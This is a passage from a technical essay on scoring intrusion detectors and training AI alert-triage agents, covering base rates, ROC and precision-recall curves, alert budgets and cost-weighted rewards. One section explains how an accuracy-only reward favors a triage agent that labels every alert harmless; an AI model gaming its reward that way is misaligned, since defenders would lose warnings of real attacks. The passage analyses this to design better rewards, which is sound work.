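Here w is the signal's weight, which is lower for rules that fire often. Two signals of weight 0.5 bring the risk to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. When the system also passed risk between linked accounts, machines and services, recall on attacks that crossed several systems rose from 62% to 81%, with at most ten false alarms a day. The simulator recorded every log and every link, which favors this method. On real login records from a single source, Canale's systems found the test attackers within that limit only once.

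Evidence that an item is harmless can also reduce false alarms. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) describes a detector that examines each program or file in several ways. A harmless item that looks odd in one way often looks normal in the others, so its combined score stays below the alarm threshold.

Defenders can also gather evidence by waiting. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) noted that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are a tiny share of users, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. They derived the optimal time to wait between receiving a signal and acting on it. Because that policy is hard to apply in many situations, they also studied a simpler "myopic" one. In simulations, it behaved much like the optimal policy and did better than common alternatives, including "m-strike" policies, under which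 defenders act after a fixed number of signals. Waiting is risky, though, because a ransomware attack can be complete in under an hour.

These replies weaken Axelsson's claim about individual detectors. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 can be useful as one stage of a larger system. But the stages together still have to overcome the 50,000-to-1 imbalance, using evidence that is at least partly independent. Each stage can also miss real attacks.

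### The agent that always answers "harmless"

The rarity of attacks also means that a reward for accuracy alone favors an agent that never raises an alarm. On Axelsson's network, an agent that calls every event harmless makes two mistakes a day and is right 99.998% of the time. A detector that catches both intrusions but raises 100 false alarms a day is right 99.9% of the time. Even the detector with 70% recall and one false alarm a day would gain little from this reward, though it would be excellent in practice. It averages 1.6 mistakes a day, so its accuracy is only 0.0004 percentage points higher than that of the agent that never raises an alarm.

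A detector is more accurate than one that never raises an alarm only if it catches more attacks than it raises false alarms, so its precision must be above 50%. An analyst might be willing to read ten alerts to catch one attack, but a detector with that ratio would score lower on accuracy than one that never raises an alarm. Erbacher calls accuracy irrelevant to intrusion detection because it gives a correctly ignored packet, which is worth nothing to the defender, the same weight as a caught attack.

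One safeguard is to require a minimum recall. *REFINE* (2026), which describes an alert-triage system, sets the goal of maximizing accuracy subject to a recall of 1.0. An agent that labels every alert harmless fails this requirement because its recall is zero. Escalating every alert would meet it, but with very low accuracy, so both conditions are needed. They account only for attacks that somebody has already identified.

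A better reward alone doesn't supply enough useful training cases. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed rewards, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's training signal is strongest when half the attempts in a group are right.

Suppose a policy escalates any event on Axelsson's network with a probability of 1%, and training samples a group of four responses per event. About 4% of groups will then contain at least one escalation. In a day's traffic, training will discourage escalation on roughly 3,900 harmless events. It could encourage escalation on an intrusion only when some responses in the group escalate and others don't, which happens about once every 13 days. The policy might still learn to treat intrusions differently from harmless events, but it gets almost no examples of correct escalation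 to learn from.

*DAPO* (2025) introduced a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has a full batch of prompts with mixed results. This avoids wasted updates, but harmless events would still dominate the batch. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such filtering with and without balancing the classes. On hospital records in which 22% of patients were readmitted, the model trained without balancing predicted readmission for only 6%. On legal contracts, where the rarest of three classes made up 11%, omitting balancing didn't hurt classification scores, so imbalance doesn't always cause this collapse. Both imbalances are mild compared with a base rate of 0.002%.

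Balancing the training data brings back the problem of the medical test. If half the training events are attacks, an agent that correctly classifies 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless events earns 99% of the available reward. On Axelsson's network, the same agent would raise 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 0.2% of its alerts would be real.

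## ROC curves and other ways to score a detector

When an agent trains on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, its reward doesn't reflect the base rate of attacks. The ROC curve, the standard tool for comparing detectors, doesn't reflect it either. It plots recall against false-alarm rate as a detector's threshold varies. *Are Intrusion Detection Studies Evaluated Consistently?*, a literature review, identified 22 measures in common use for intrusion detectors and found that studies rarely consider the trade-offs between them. Two measures can rank the same detectors differently, so the choice of measure also determines what kind of agent a reward will produce.

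### Building the curve

Many detectors give each item a score and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold. *ROC Graphs* (Fawcett, 2003) builds a curve from twenty scored items, ten from each class. If the items were logins, ten of them thefts, the threshold would start above the highest score and drop past one login at a time. Each theft it passed would add a tenth to recall, and each harmless login would add a tenth to the false-alarm rate.

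| Threshold | Login it has just passed | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Theft | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Theft | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Harmless | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | Theft | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.55 | Theft | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.54 | Theft | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 0.1 | Harmless | 1 | 1 |

Each theft moves the curve a step up, and each harmless login moves it a step to the right. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector never raises an alert, and ends at the top right, where it flags every login. Guessing produces a diagonal line between these points, because a detector that flags a random 30% of logins catches 30% of the thefts and flags 30% of the harmless logins. A good detector's curve rises steeply toward the top left corner.

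The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. The twenty logins form 100 pairs of one theft and one harmless login. The theft has the higher score in 68 of them, so the area is 0.68. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The area measures only the ranking, so a detector with an excellent area can still run at a bad operating point. In another of Fawcett's examples, a classifier ranks ten items perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 misclassifies two of them. Canale found a similar problem over time in a malware classifier. Its area never fell below 0.9986 in eleven months, but the threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

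Now suppose there are ten times as many harmless logins, with the same spread of scores. At a threshold of 0.54, the detector flags 10 of 100 harmless logins instead of 1 of 10, so the false-alarm rate is still 0.1. Neither the curve nor its area changes. This helps in comparing detectors, because the share of fraud in real transactions varies from month to month and from place to place, as Fawcett notes. If a measure changed with that share, developers could mistake a change in the traffic for a change in the detector. Developers can also test on data with plenty of attacks and apply the resulting curve where attacks are rare, provided that the kinds of attacks and harmless items are the same in both places.

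But the share of the analyst's alerts that are real at that threshold falls from five of six to five of fifteen when the number of harmless logins increases.

### A detector that wins on the curve and fails in use

Count single audit records on Axelsson's network, which produces a million a day, 20 of them from attacks. Two detectors compare as follows.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
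| Recall | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Youden's J | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Attack records caught per day | 19 | 12 |
| False alarms per day | about 10,000 | about 10 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 55% |

Youden's J is recall minus false-alarm rate, which is the height of a detector's point above the diagonal. By this measure A is far better, but its users would have to read about 10,000 false alarms to find 19 attack records. The difference in false-alarm rates is almost invisible on the graph. On a plot ten centimeters wide, A's point is one millimeter from the left edge and B's is a thousandth of a millimeter from it.

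The area under the ROC curve doesn't help. An agent that answers only "escalate" or "close" has a single point on the graph, and the area under the lines joining that point to the two corners is (1 + J) / 2, which is 0.97 for A and 0.80 for B. The same formula gives the average reward when half the training events are attacks and each correct verdict earns 1. Balanced training therefore rewards J and would push a policy toward A.

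*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) shows that maximizing J is the same as minimizing a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, where each missed attack counts as much as (1 − base rate) / base rate false alarms. On Axelsson's network, that is 49,999 false alarms. A raises only about 1,400 more false alarms than B for each extra attack record it catches, so A has the higher J. As attacks become rarer, maximizing J allows more false alarms for each extra attack caught.

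In the equation of Rad and colleagues, J is enough to tell whether a policy learns from a verifier. But SOC analysts also have to read every false alarm, and the number of false alarms depends on how many harmless items the detector scores.

Rewarding precision alone fails in the opposite way. A detector that raises one alert a day, always on a real attack record, has 100% precision and 5% recall. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that precision reaches its maximum as the false-alarm rate goes to zero, even if recall also goes to zero.

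Like A, a detector that outputs scores can have a large area under its ROC curve and still perform badly at low false-alarm rates. Canale tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on harmless software built with tools absent from its training data. The area was 0.958, but recall was zero at every target false-alarm rate of 1% or below. False-alarm rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the graph, so a detector that catches nothing there can still have an area of up to 0.99.

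One remedy is to measure only the useful part of the graph. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) notes that even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 may be too high in practice when imbalance is severe, and computes a partial area up to a chosen limit f:

partial area = area under the ROC curve between false-alarm rates 0 and f

Dividing by f gives the average recall over that range. If analysts on Axelsson's network can read 100 false alarms a day, f is 0.0001. If we draw a straight line from the corner to each detector's point, the average recall is about 0.57 for B and below 0.01 for A. The straight line represents discarding a detector's alerts at random, which is the only way to bring A within the limit if its threshold is fixed.

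### How intrusion-detection research used the curve

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detectors for DARPA in 1998 and 1999 and presented the results as ROC curves. In a 2000 critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh accepted that ROC analysis is powerful but argued that its assumptions might not hold for these detectors.

One objection was that detectors that match known patterns have no threshold to vary, because a pattern either matches or it doesn't. Such a detector has only one real point on the graph, and the lines from that point to the corners describe settings it doesn't have. Lincoln Laboratory asked for graded scores in the 1999 round. In the discussion, someone suggested that a detector that recognizes an attack in four steps could report 25% confidence after the first step, 50% after the second, and so on. McHugh compared this to saying that a recognizer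 for "abcd" has half recognized "acbd".

McHugh also objected to the evaluation's unit of analysis. The evaluation counted false alarms per session, but McHugh argued that they should be divided by the number of decisions the detector made, which differs between systems.

Later plots replaced the false-alarm rate with false alarms per day. McHugh traced this practice to software that picks out words in recorded speech, whose military customers could handle only so many alarms in a given time. But the daily count depends on the traffic as well as the detector, and anyone could change it by altering the timestamps in the test data. The test network carried only tens of kilobits per second, and McHugh estimated that traffic of megabits per second might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day. McHugh thought that total alerts, real and false, would often be a better axis for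 showing an operator's workload, with the data rate stated.

In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) criticized the results that researchers were willing to call good. One study they reviewed reported 99.9% recall at a 14% false-alarm rate without making clear whether it counted packets or sessions. Another described its false-alarm rate as "only 4.6%". At that rate, Axelsson's network would produce about 46,000 false alarms a day from its million records. A third study measured recall at ten false alarms a day and found 40% on a university network and 64% on the Lincoln Laboratory data. Those figures are lower than 99.9%, but they are much more useful to a defender because they are tied to a daily number of false alarms.

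### Precision-recall curves and the dispute over them

A precision-recall curve uses the same sorted list to plot precision against recall at each threshold. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, so every false alarm lowers it. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision at the thresholds where the detector first flags each real attack. For the twenty logins, that area is 0.74. With ten times as many harmless logins, it falls to 0.35, while the ROC area stays at 0.68.

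Many researchers conclude that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever one class is rare. *robROSE* (2020), a paper on fraud detection, argues that ROC curves may look too optimistic on highly imbalanced data and that the precision-recall area shows differences between models better. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this as a general rule. Of the 424 publications they found making the claim, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

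Their mathematical argument compares the two areas directly:

ROC area = 1 − average of FAR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of [FAR(t) / alert rate(t)]

FAR(t) is the false-alarm rate at threshold t, and the alert rate is the share of all items that score above t. Both averages use the score of each real attack as a threshold. The only difference that depends on the detector is the division by the alert rate, which gives more weight to false alarms among the highest-scoring items.

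Near the top of the ranking of the twenty logins, a harmless login with a score of 0.7 is just above a theft with 0.6. Near the bottom, a harmless login with 0.33 is just above a theft with 0.30. Swapping either pair raises the ROC area by 0.01, but swapping the top pair raises the precision-recall area by 0.025, while swapping the bottom pair raises it by only 0.003.

McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the two measures based on how the model will be used. In cancer screening, where a missed case is very harmful, doctors set a low threshold, so mistakes near the bottom of the list matter and the ROC area is better. The precision-recall area is better when a laboratory can test only the most promising drug candidates, because mistakes near the top then matter more.

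A missed attack can do serious harm, as a missed cancer can, but a SOC can't lower its threshold the way a cancer clinic can. On Axelsson's network, a false-alarm rate of just 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day. Analysts only have time to check the highest-ranked alerts, so the area under the precision-recall curve suits them better. That choice follows from their limited time, not from the rarity of attacks, so it supports the rule that McDermott and colleagues propose rather than the one they attack.

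The precision-recall area can also favor groups in which attacks are common. McDermott and colleagues simulated one group with a base rate of 5% and another with 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. When they chose by precision-recall area, the ranking improved in the 5% group and got worse in the 1% group. On real data, the effect was mixed when the groups had similar base rates and grew as the rates moved further apart. If thieves attack a company's email accounts far more often than its production servers, choosing a detector by this measure could make it worse at ranking attacks on the servers.

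*Resolving power* (2023) notes that the ROC and precision-recall areas rank two detectors identically when one curve is better throughout. When the curves cross, the precision-recall area favors the detector that does better at low false-alarm rates. But small samples and strong imbalance make the measured curve imprecise, so its area is hard to estimate from a few attacks. At the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied, alerts covered only three successful attacks in 19 months, so recall measured on those attacks could take only four values.

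### Putting the expected base rate into the score

A precision-recall curve reflects the base rate of the test data, which may be very different from the base rate on a working network. Cárdenas and colleagues solve this by calculating precision with Bayes' theorem instead of measuring it on the test data. They take recall and the false-alarm rate from the ROC curve, insert the base rate that defenders expect, and plot recall against the resulting precision. Because nobody knows the base rate exactly, they draw one curve for each plausible value. They call the result an intrusion detector operating characteristic.

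For detectors A and B, the calculation gives the following precision.

| Share of items that are attacks | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 86% |
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 5.7% |

The top row uses the share of attacks in Tsegai and colleagues' triage benchmark. On a test set with that share, A would look like the better detector because it catches far more attacks and nearly all its alerts are real.

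Attackers can influence these figures too. Cárdenas and colleagues consider intruders who change how often they attack, evade detection some of the time, or send harmless traffic designed to set off alerts. If a share α of harmless items is of this last kind, the false-alarm rate rises to

α + (1 − α) × original false-alarm rate

If attackers can do this to one harmless record in a thousand, B raises about 1,010 false alarms a day instead of ten, and its precision falls from 55% to 1.2%. B's advantage depends on a very low false-alarm rate, which attackers may be able to raise.

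Gu and colleagues proposed a single number that also includes the base rate, the intrusion detection capability. It measures how much of the uncertainty about an item the detector removes:

capability = (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) / uncertainty before

Uncertainty here is entropy, measured in bits. For an item that has probability p of being an attack, it is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

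Before the detector classifies an item, p is the base rate. Afterward, p is the precision if there was an alert, or the chance that the item is a missed attack if there wasn't, and the formula averages over the two cases. A useless detector scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On Axelsson's network, A scores about 0.35 and B about 0.50, so B is better by this measure.

Its inventors wanted to avoid subjective judgments about how much each kind of error matters. Cárdenas and colleagues reply that the measure weights the errors anyway, without letting anyone choose the weights. They applied it to a detector from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, where the base rate was 6.52 in 100,000. At the operating point the measure rated best, a missed attack implicitly counted as much as about 59 false alarms. Under J, it would have counted as much as about 15,000. Nobody responsible for the network chose either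 weight, and an operator would find it hard to relate bits of uncertainty to a day's work.

### Recall within an alert budget

Canale starts from the analysts' time. The measure sorts alerts from the highest score to the lowest and counts the attacks found before the false alarms exceed a daily budget B:

recall within B = highest recall(t) for which FAR(t) × harmless items per day ≤ B

In the simulated company, this greatly changed the ranking of methods. Signatures, the single-event rules, find 73% of attacks at 4,640 false alarms a day but only 1% within a budget of 100. The table uses a budget of ten. "Fusion" is the risk score for each account or machine, and "graph fusion" also passes risk between linked ones. "Tuned" methods learn to ignore rules that keep firing on particular harmless accounts or machines.

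| Method | Recall at own setting | False alarms per day at own setting | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Graph fusion, untuned | 76% | 688 | 18% |
| Fusion weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned correlation rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The two methods at the top of the table have the highest plain recall but find the fewest attacks within the budget. Most of the improvement comes from better ordering. Fusion without rarity weighting also has a recall of 62%, but it finds only 10% of attacks within the budget. Giving less weight to rules that fire often raises this to 49%.

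These figures somewhat overstate every method's performance, because each threshold is the best one for the data it is scored on, and defenders can't know that threshold in advance. When Canale fixed the thresholds on three simulated worlds and tested them on seven others, the tuned fusion methods kept their recall to within a percentage point. Their false alarms averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 a day, but each method exceeded ten a day in two to four of the seven worlds. A threshold that meets a false-alarm budget on past data may therefore exceed it on new data.

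A budget for false alarms also leaves out the time analysts spend on real alerts, which is why McHugh preferred to count total alerts. Canale made a similar count using dossiers, which each hold all the alerts on one account or machine within 24 hours. Analysts who read the ten highest-scoring dossiers a day would find 46% of attacks with graph fusion, 25% with tuned rules and 21% with tuned fusion without the graph. The order of the last two reverses under a budget of ten false alarms a day, where tuned fusion without the graph finds 63% of attacks and tuned rules find 52%. The simulated company has about 35 attacks a day, so real alerts take up far more of the queue than they would at most companies.

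The measure also depends on the size of the network, which was McHugh's complaint about false alarms per day. If the budget of false alarms is fixed, ten times as much harmless activity requires a false-alarm rate ten times lower. Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten and found that false alarms from signatures rose from about 4,600 a day to 65,000. Another method, which sends severe warnings from running programs straight to analysts and combines the rest, saw its recall within ten false alarms a day fall from 0.62 to 0.32. This dependence is a flaw when comparing detectors in the abstract, but a SOC can use it to judge whether a detector will still be useful after the company grows, which an ROC curve doesn't show.

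This measure is harder to use as a reward than as a test. It needs scores that rank alerts, but the small language models that Canale trained for triage stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer. The measure also describes a whole day's verdicts, while GRPO rewards each response separately. A single verdict on the 3:12 login has no recall, and whether one more false alarm exceeds the budget depends on every other alert that day. Giving every verdict the whole day's score would reward mistakes along with correct decisions. To reward verdicts one at a time, developers have to set a penalty for each kind of error.

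## What errors cost, and how a reward sets their price

Suppose an agent estimates a 2% chance that the 3:12 login was a theft. Whether it should escalate the alert depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, here an escalation that wastes an analyst's time, and let M be the cost of a miss, here the closure of an alert on a real attack. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If p is the probability of an attack, escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and closing has an expected cost of p × M. Escalating is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than p × M, which rearranges to

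p > C / (C + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the agent should escalate only when the probability of an attack is above 0.5, so it should close an alert with a probability of 0.02. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The agent should then escalate the same alert, even though 98 of every 100 such escalations will be false alarms.

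Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied this rule to alert triage in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They set M at ten times C, which gives a threshold of 0.0909, and report that this cut the total cost of errors by orders of magnitude compared with escalating only above 0.7. But they chose the ratio of ten themselves, used fixed rules in place of human analysts, and scored the results with the same costs they had used to set the threshold, so some of the advantage came from the test's design.

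The rule also works only if p is a real probability. Among alerts that an agent rates at 0.1%, about one in a thousand should be an attack. The small models that rated every answer at 0.9 in Canale's tests would fail this requirement, and so would a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless records. If a model trained that way gives a record a 95% chance of being an attack, it is putting the odds of an attack at 19 to 1. On Axelsson's network, harmless records outnumber attack records by 49,999 to 1, so the true probability is about 0.04%. The model would have to give the record about a 98% chance before the true probability reached the 0.1% threshold.

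### The matching point on the ROC curve

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its recall and its false-alarm rate. For each item examined, the extra recall saves base rate × (gain in recall) × M, while the extra false alarms cost (1 − base rate) × (gain in false-alarm rate) × C. The two balance when

gain in recall / gain in false-alarm rate = (1 − base rate) / base rate × C / M

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The curve starts steep and then flattens, and the operating point with the lowest expected cost is where the slope has fallen to the value on the right. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, draw straight lines with this slope across the ROC graph, and all points on the same line have the same expected cost. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, use error costs in a similar way to find the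 best setting for a single intrusion detector and for a pair.

On Axelsson's network, when M is a thousand times C, the slope is 49,999 / 1,000, or about 50. An extra percentage point of false alarms is therefore worth accepting only if recall rises by about 50 points. Moving from detector B to detector A adds about one point of false alarms but only 35 points of recall, so B has the lower cost. The table gives the daily cost of errors in multiples of C, counting each missed attack record as a separate miss.

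| Agent | M = 100 × C | M = 1,000 × C | M = 10,000 × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Detector B (recall 0.60, about 10 false alarms) | 810 | 8,010 | 80,010 |
| Detector A (recall 0.95, about 10,000 false alarms) | 10,100 | 11,000 | 20,000 |

B is cheaper than A until a miss costs about 1,430 times as much as a false alarm. Above that ratio, A is cheaper.

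### Comparing detectors when the ratio is unknown

A team that doesn't know its ratio can use a cost curve, which Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, developed as an alternative to the ROC curve. The horizontal axis combines the base rate with the two costs:

x = (base rate × M) / (base rate × M + (1 − base rate) × C)

When x is near 0, almost all the possible cost comes from false alarms. When it is near 1, almost all of it comes from misses. The vertical axis is the detector's expected cost as a share of the cost of getting every item wrong:

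y = (1 − recall) × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

A detector with a fixed threshold is a straight line on this graph, running from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. A's line rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and B's rises from 0.00001 to 0.40. They cross at x = 0.028, which corresponds to the ratio of about 1,430 on Axelsson's network. The team can choose between them without knowing its exact ratio, as long as it knows which side of the crossing that ratio falls on.

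The graph also has a line for an agent that never raises an alarm, from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. A's line is above it until x reaches about 0.01. On Axelsson's network, running A is therefore worse than having no detector unless a miss is more than about 526 times as bad as a false alarm. Drummond and Holte found a similar problem when they approximately reproduced a published comparison of training methods on sonar data. The comparison included cost ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, and at those ratios none of the classifiers they reproduced did better than always giving the same answer.

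A team can't work out how much money it will lose from a cost curve alone, because y is only a share of the worst possible cost. To get a dollar figure, the team needs the actual values of C and M.

### The ratio inside every reward

Developers who write a reward for triage choose a ratio of M to C, whether or not they think of it that way.

| | Alert is an attack | Alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
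| Agent escalates | +1 | −0.1 |
| Agent closes | −1 | +0.1 |

On an attack, the right decision earns 2 more than the wrong one, so M is 2. On a harmless alert, the difference is 0.2, so C is 0.2. The ratio of M to C is 10 and the threshold is 0.0909. The threshold depends only on these differences. If the developers raise the bonus for a correct closure to 0.5, perhaps to encourage accuracy, C triples and the threshold rises to 0.23. The agent will then close some alerts that it would have escalated before. Khanna and colleagues' experiment used a reward of 1 for any correct verdict and 0 for any wrong one, which penalizes both errors equally.

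The mix of training examples also affects how heavily a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Suppose developers want the policy to behave on Axelsson's network as if a miss were as bad as a thousand false alarms, but half of their training examples are attacks. The reward must then penalize a false alarm 50 times as heavily as a miss, because equal penalties on balanced data, like Youden's J, already make a miss equivalent to 49,999 false alarms on that network.

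Basic GRPO can remove the ratio. Suppose a real attack earns 1,000 for an escalation and 0 for a closure, and three of four responses escalate. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the relative scores are the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. A harmless alert with three correct closures out of four produces the same scores, even if a correct closure earns only 1. When the verdict alone decides the reward, GRPO therefore preserves which verdict was better but not by how much. If the policy can't distinguish attacks from harmless cases within some type of alert, it will learn to escalate that type only if more than half of that type's training examples are attacks, however large the reward for catching one. Developers can restore the ratio's effect by leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, or by including more examples of the class in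 which errors do more harm.

Written instructions also affect the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. In the design Tsegai and colleagues tested, the judging agent's prompt warns that a closed alert may get no further human review, and that failing to find related attack activity isn't enough reason to close one. These instructions clearly favor escalation but give no numerical threshold, so finding the threshold they produce requires measuring the agent's decisions.

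Few security teams could put the right number on the cost of an error. Provost and Fawcett observe that error costs are seldom known precisely and often change, and the available evidence for security supports this.

### What a false alarm costs

The most direct cost is analysts' time. Khanna and colleagues estimated about an hour per escalated alert, while Erbacher's staffing example allowed five minutes, so C differs about twelvefold between them before counting other costs. Even five minutes can be too long. At the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied, automatic blocking handled 45% of alerts, which left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine spent an eight-hour day reading alerts at five minutes each, they would get through 864, or 6% of those left.

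AI agents can make the first look much cheaper. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents questions about two recorded attacks and charged them for model use and outside lookups. Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced, earned 93.9% of the available points for less than a dollar per question. The scores may be too high, because the attack data is public and some models could answer questions without looking at the logs. Doubling a cheaper model's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. These figures leave out the cost of the time a person spends reviewing the agent's answer, which is the main cost of an escalation.

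*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is the best-known account of how analysts experience false alarms. It draws on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven SOCs. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often produced false alarms. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Survey answers varied widely, with one respondent reporting a real threat in about one of every 100 alerts investigated and another reporting 50 in 200.

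The interviewees attributed most of these alerts to benign triggers rather than faulty detection. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off because it also detected real attacks. The researchers think the distinction between benign triggers and faulty detection may explain why an earlier interview study found that SOC staff didn't consider false alarms a serious problem. The distinction has little effect on C, though, because someone has to check the alert in either case.

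False alarms can also make misses more likely. Alahmadi and colleagues describe how people who get too many alarms come to distrust them and respond less. Their main example is the 2013 breach at the retailer Target. A $1.6 million detection system identified the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, but the SOC took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. One case can't establish that earlier false alarms caused the inaction, and interviews can't measure how much attention analysts lose. Still, the effect could change which detector is the better choice. If analysts working through A's 10,000 false alarms overlooked 40% of the real alerts, A would deliver only 11.4 attack records a day, fewer than B's 12.

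Analysts' incentives also affect how much each error matters. Some SOCs judge their staff by how many cases they close, which rewards quick closures. Several interviewees at companies that monitor other organizations' networks said they felt pressure to report anything suspicious, because a miss could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Another described fines for making a customer's service unavailable, which would make a wrong containment more expensive. An agent trained on labels and escalation records from these teams would learn different relative weights for these errors depending on the team. False alarms may also do harm by leading staff to leave. In a 2022 survey about cloud security alerts, reported by Security Magazine, 62% of respondents said that alert fatigue had contributed to turnover, but this is their opinion of the cause rather than a count of resignations.

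False alarms can do far more harm when software acts on them itself. On April 21, 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus program mistook svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, for a virus. Computers running Windows XP crashed or restarted repeatedly. The Associated Press reported that 8,000 of 25,000 computers failed at the University of Michigan's medical school and that hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery. A faulty Microsoft Defender rule did less damage on January 13, 2023, when it deleted program shortcuts from users' Start menus and taskbars. In both cases, one mistake reached many machines at once, so the average harm per false alarm would badly understate the risk.

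The largest outage caused by security software came on July 19, 2024, when a defective CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The software hadn't mistaken a harmless file for a threat, so the outage isn't evidence about false alarms, but it indicates how much damage security software can do when it fails on many machines at once.

An agent that can both escalate and contain needs a separate threshold for each action. If a false alarm takes an hour of an analyst's time, escalation may be justified when the probability of an attack is 0.1%, but shutting down a hospital's computers requires far stronger evidence.

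### What a miss costs

The most widely quoted figure for M comes from IBM, whose 2025 report put the average cost of a data breach at $4.44 million worldwide. The estimate is based on interviews at about 600 breached organizations, which weren't a random sample, and IBM warns against drawing statistical conclusions from them. The average also covers only discovered breaches. A more basic problem for triage is that it is the cost of a whole breach, while M is the cost of closing one alert.

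A missed alert doesn't always lead to a breach, because another alert may reveal the attack. When an attacker took over a database server at the supercomputing center, the first alert came at 3:44 in the morning and an analyst cut the server off at 7:11. In that time, the attack set off about 1,100 alerts. Closing any one of them would have done almost no harm if an analyst had read another soon afterward, but closing all of them could have done a great deal of harm. The attack set off no alerts until after the break-in, and an intruder who then stayed quiet might have set off none at all.

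Even when defenders miss every early sign of an intrusion, the damage depends on how long the intruder remains, so a miss that someone corrects the next morning is much less serious than one that lasts for months. *CORTEX* (2025) cites IBM's average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

These uncertainties are large enough to change the decision. Suppose a false alarm costs $100 of an analyst's time. If every missed record on Axelsson's network led to a $4.44 million breach, M would be 44,400 times C, and detector A would be much cheaper than B. If only one miss in a hundred led to such a breach, M would be 444 times C, and A would cost more than having no detector. A becomes cheaper than B once about 3% of misses lead to such a breach. Nobody has measured that percentage for a typical SOC.

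### Limited capacity is a constraint

Choosing A would also mean paying for about 10,000 investigations a day. At $100 each, that is $1 million, and a small team couldn't carry them out at any price in the short term. Provost and Fawcett therefore treat a fixed workforce as a limit, much like Canale's alert budget but with real alerts counted too. If analysts can read K alerts a day, the task is to

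maximize recall, subject to (attacks per day × recall) + (harmless items per day × false-alarm rate) ≤ K

Suppose analysts can read 100 alerts a day. They will find more attack records with detector B than with A, even though A is the better detector if we consider only errors and count a miss as much as 10,000 false alarms. B produces 22 alerts a day, and analysts who read them all find 12 attack records. A produces about 10,019, so analysts who read 100 of them at random find an attack record about once every five days.

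When traffic is steady and the agent ranks alerts well, a limit on escalations and a price on errors can lead to the same decisions. If the agent escalates the K most suspicious alerts, the probability that the last one is an attack equals C / (C + M) for some ratio of M to C, so prices in that ratio give the same cutoff. The two rules differ when the number of suspicious alerts changes. Suppose analysts can read 100 alerts a day and M is a thousand times C. On a quiet day, the hundredth alert might have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being an attack. The agent closes it under the price rule but escalates it under the limit, because an analyst has time to read it. On a busy day, 300 alerts might pass the price threshold. The agent escalates all 300 under the price rule, but only the 100 most likely to be attacks under the limit.

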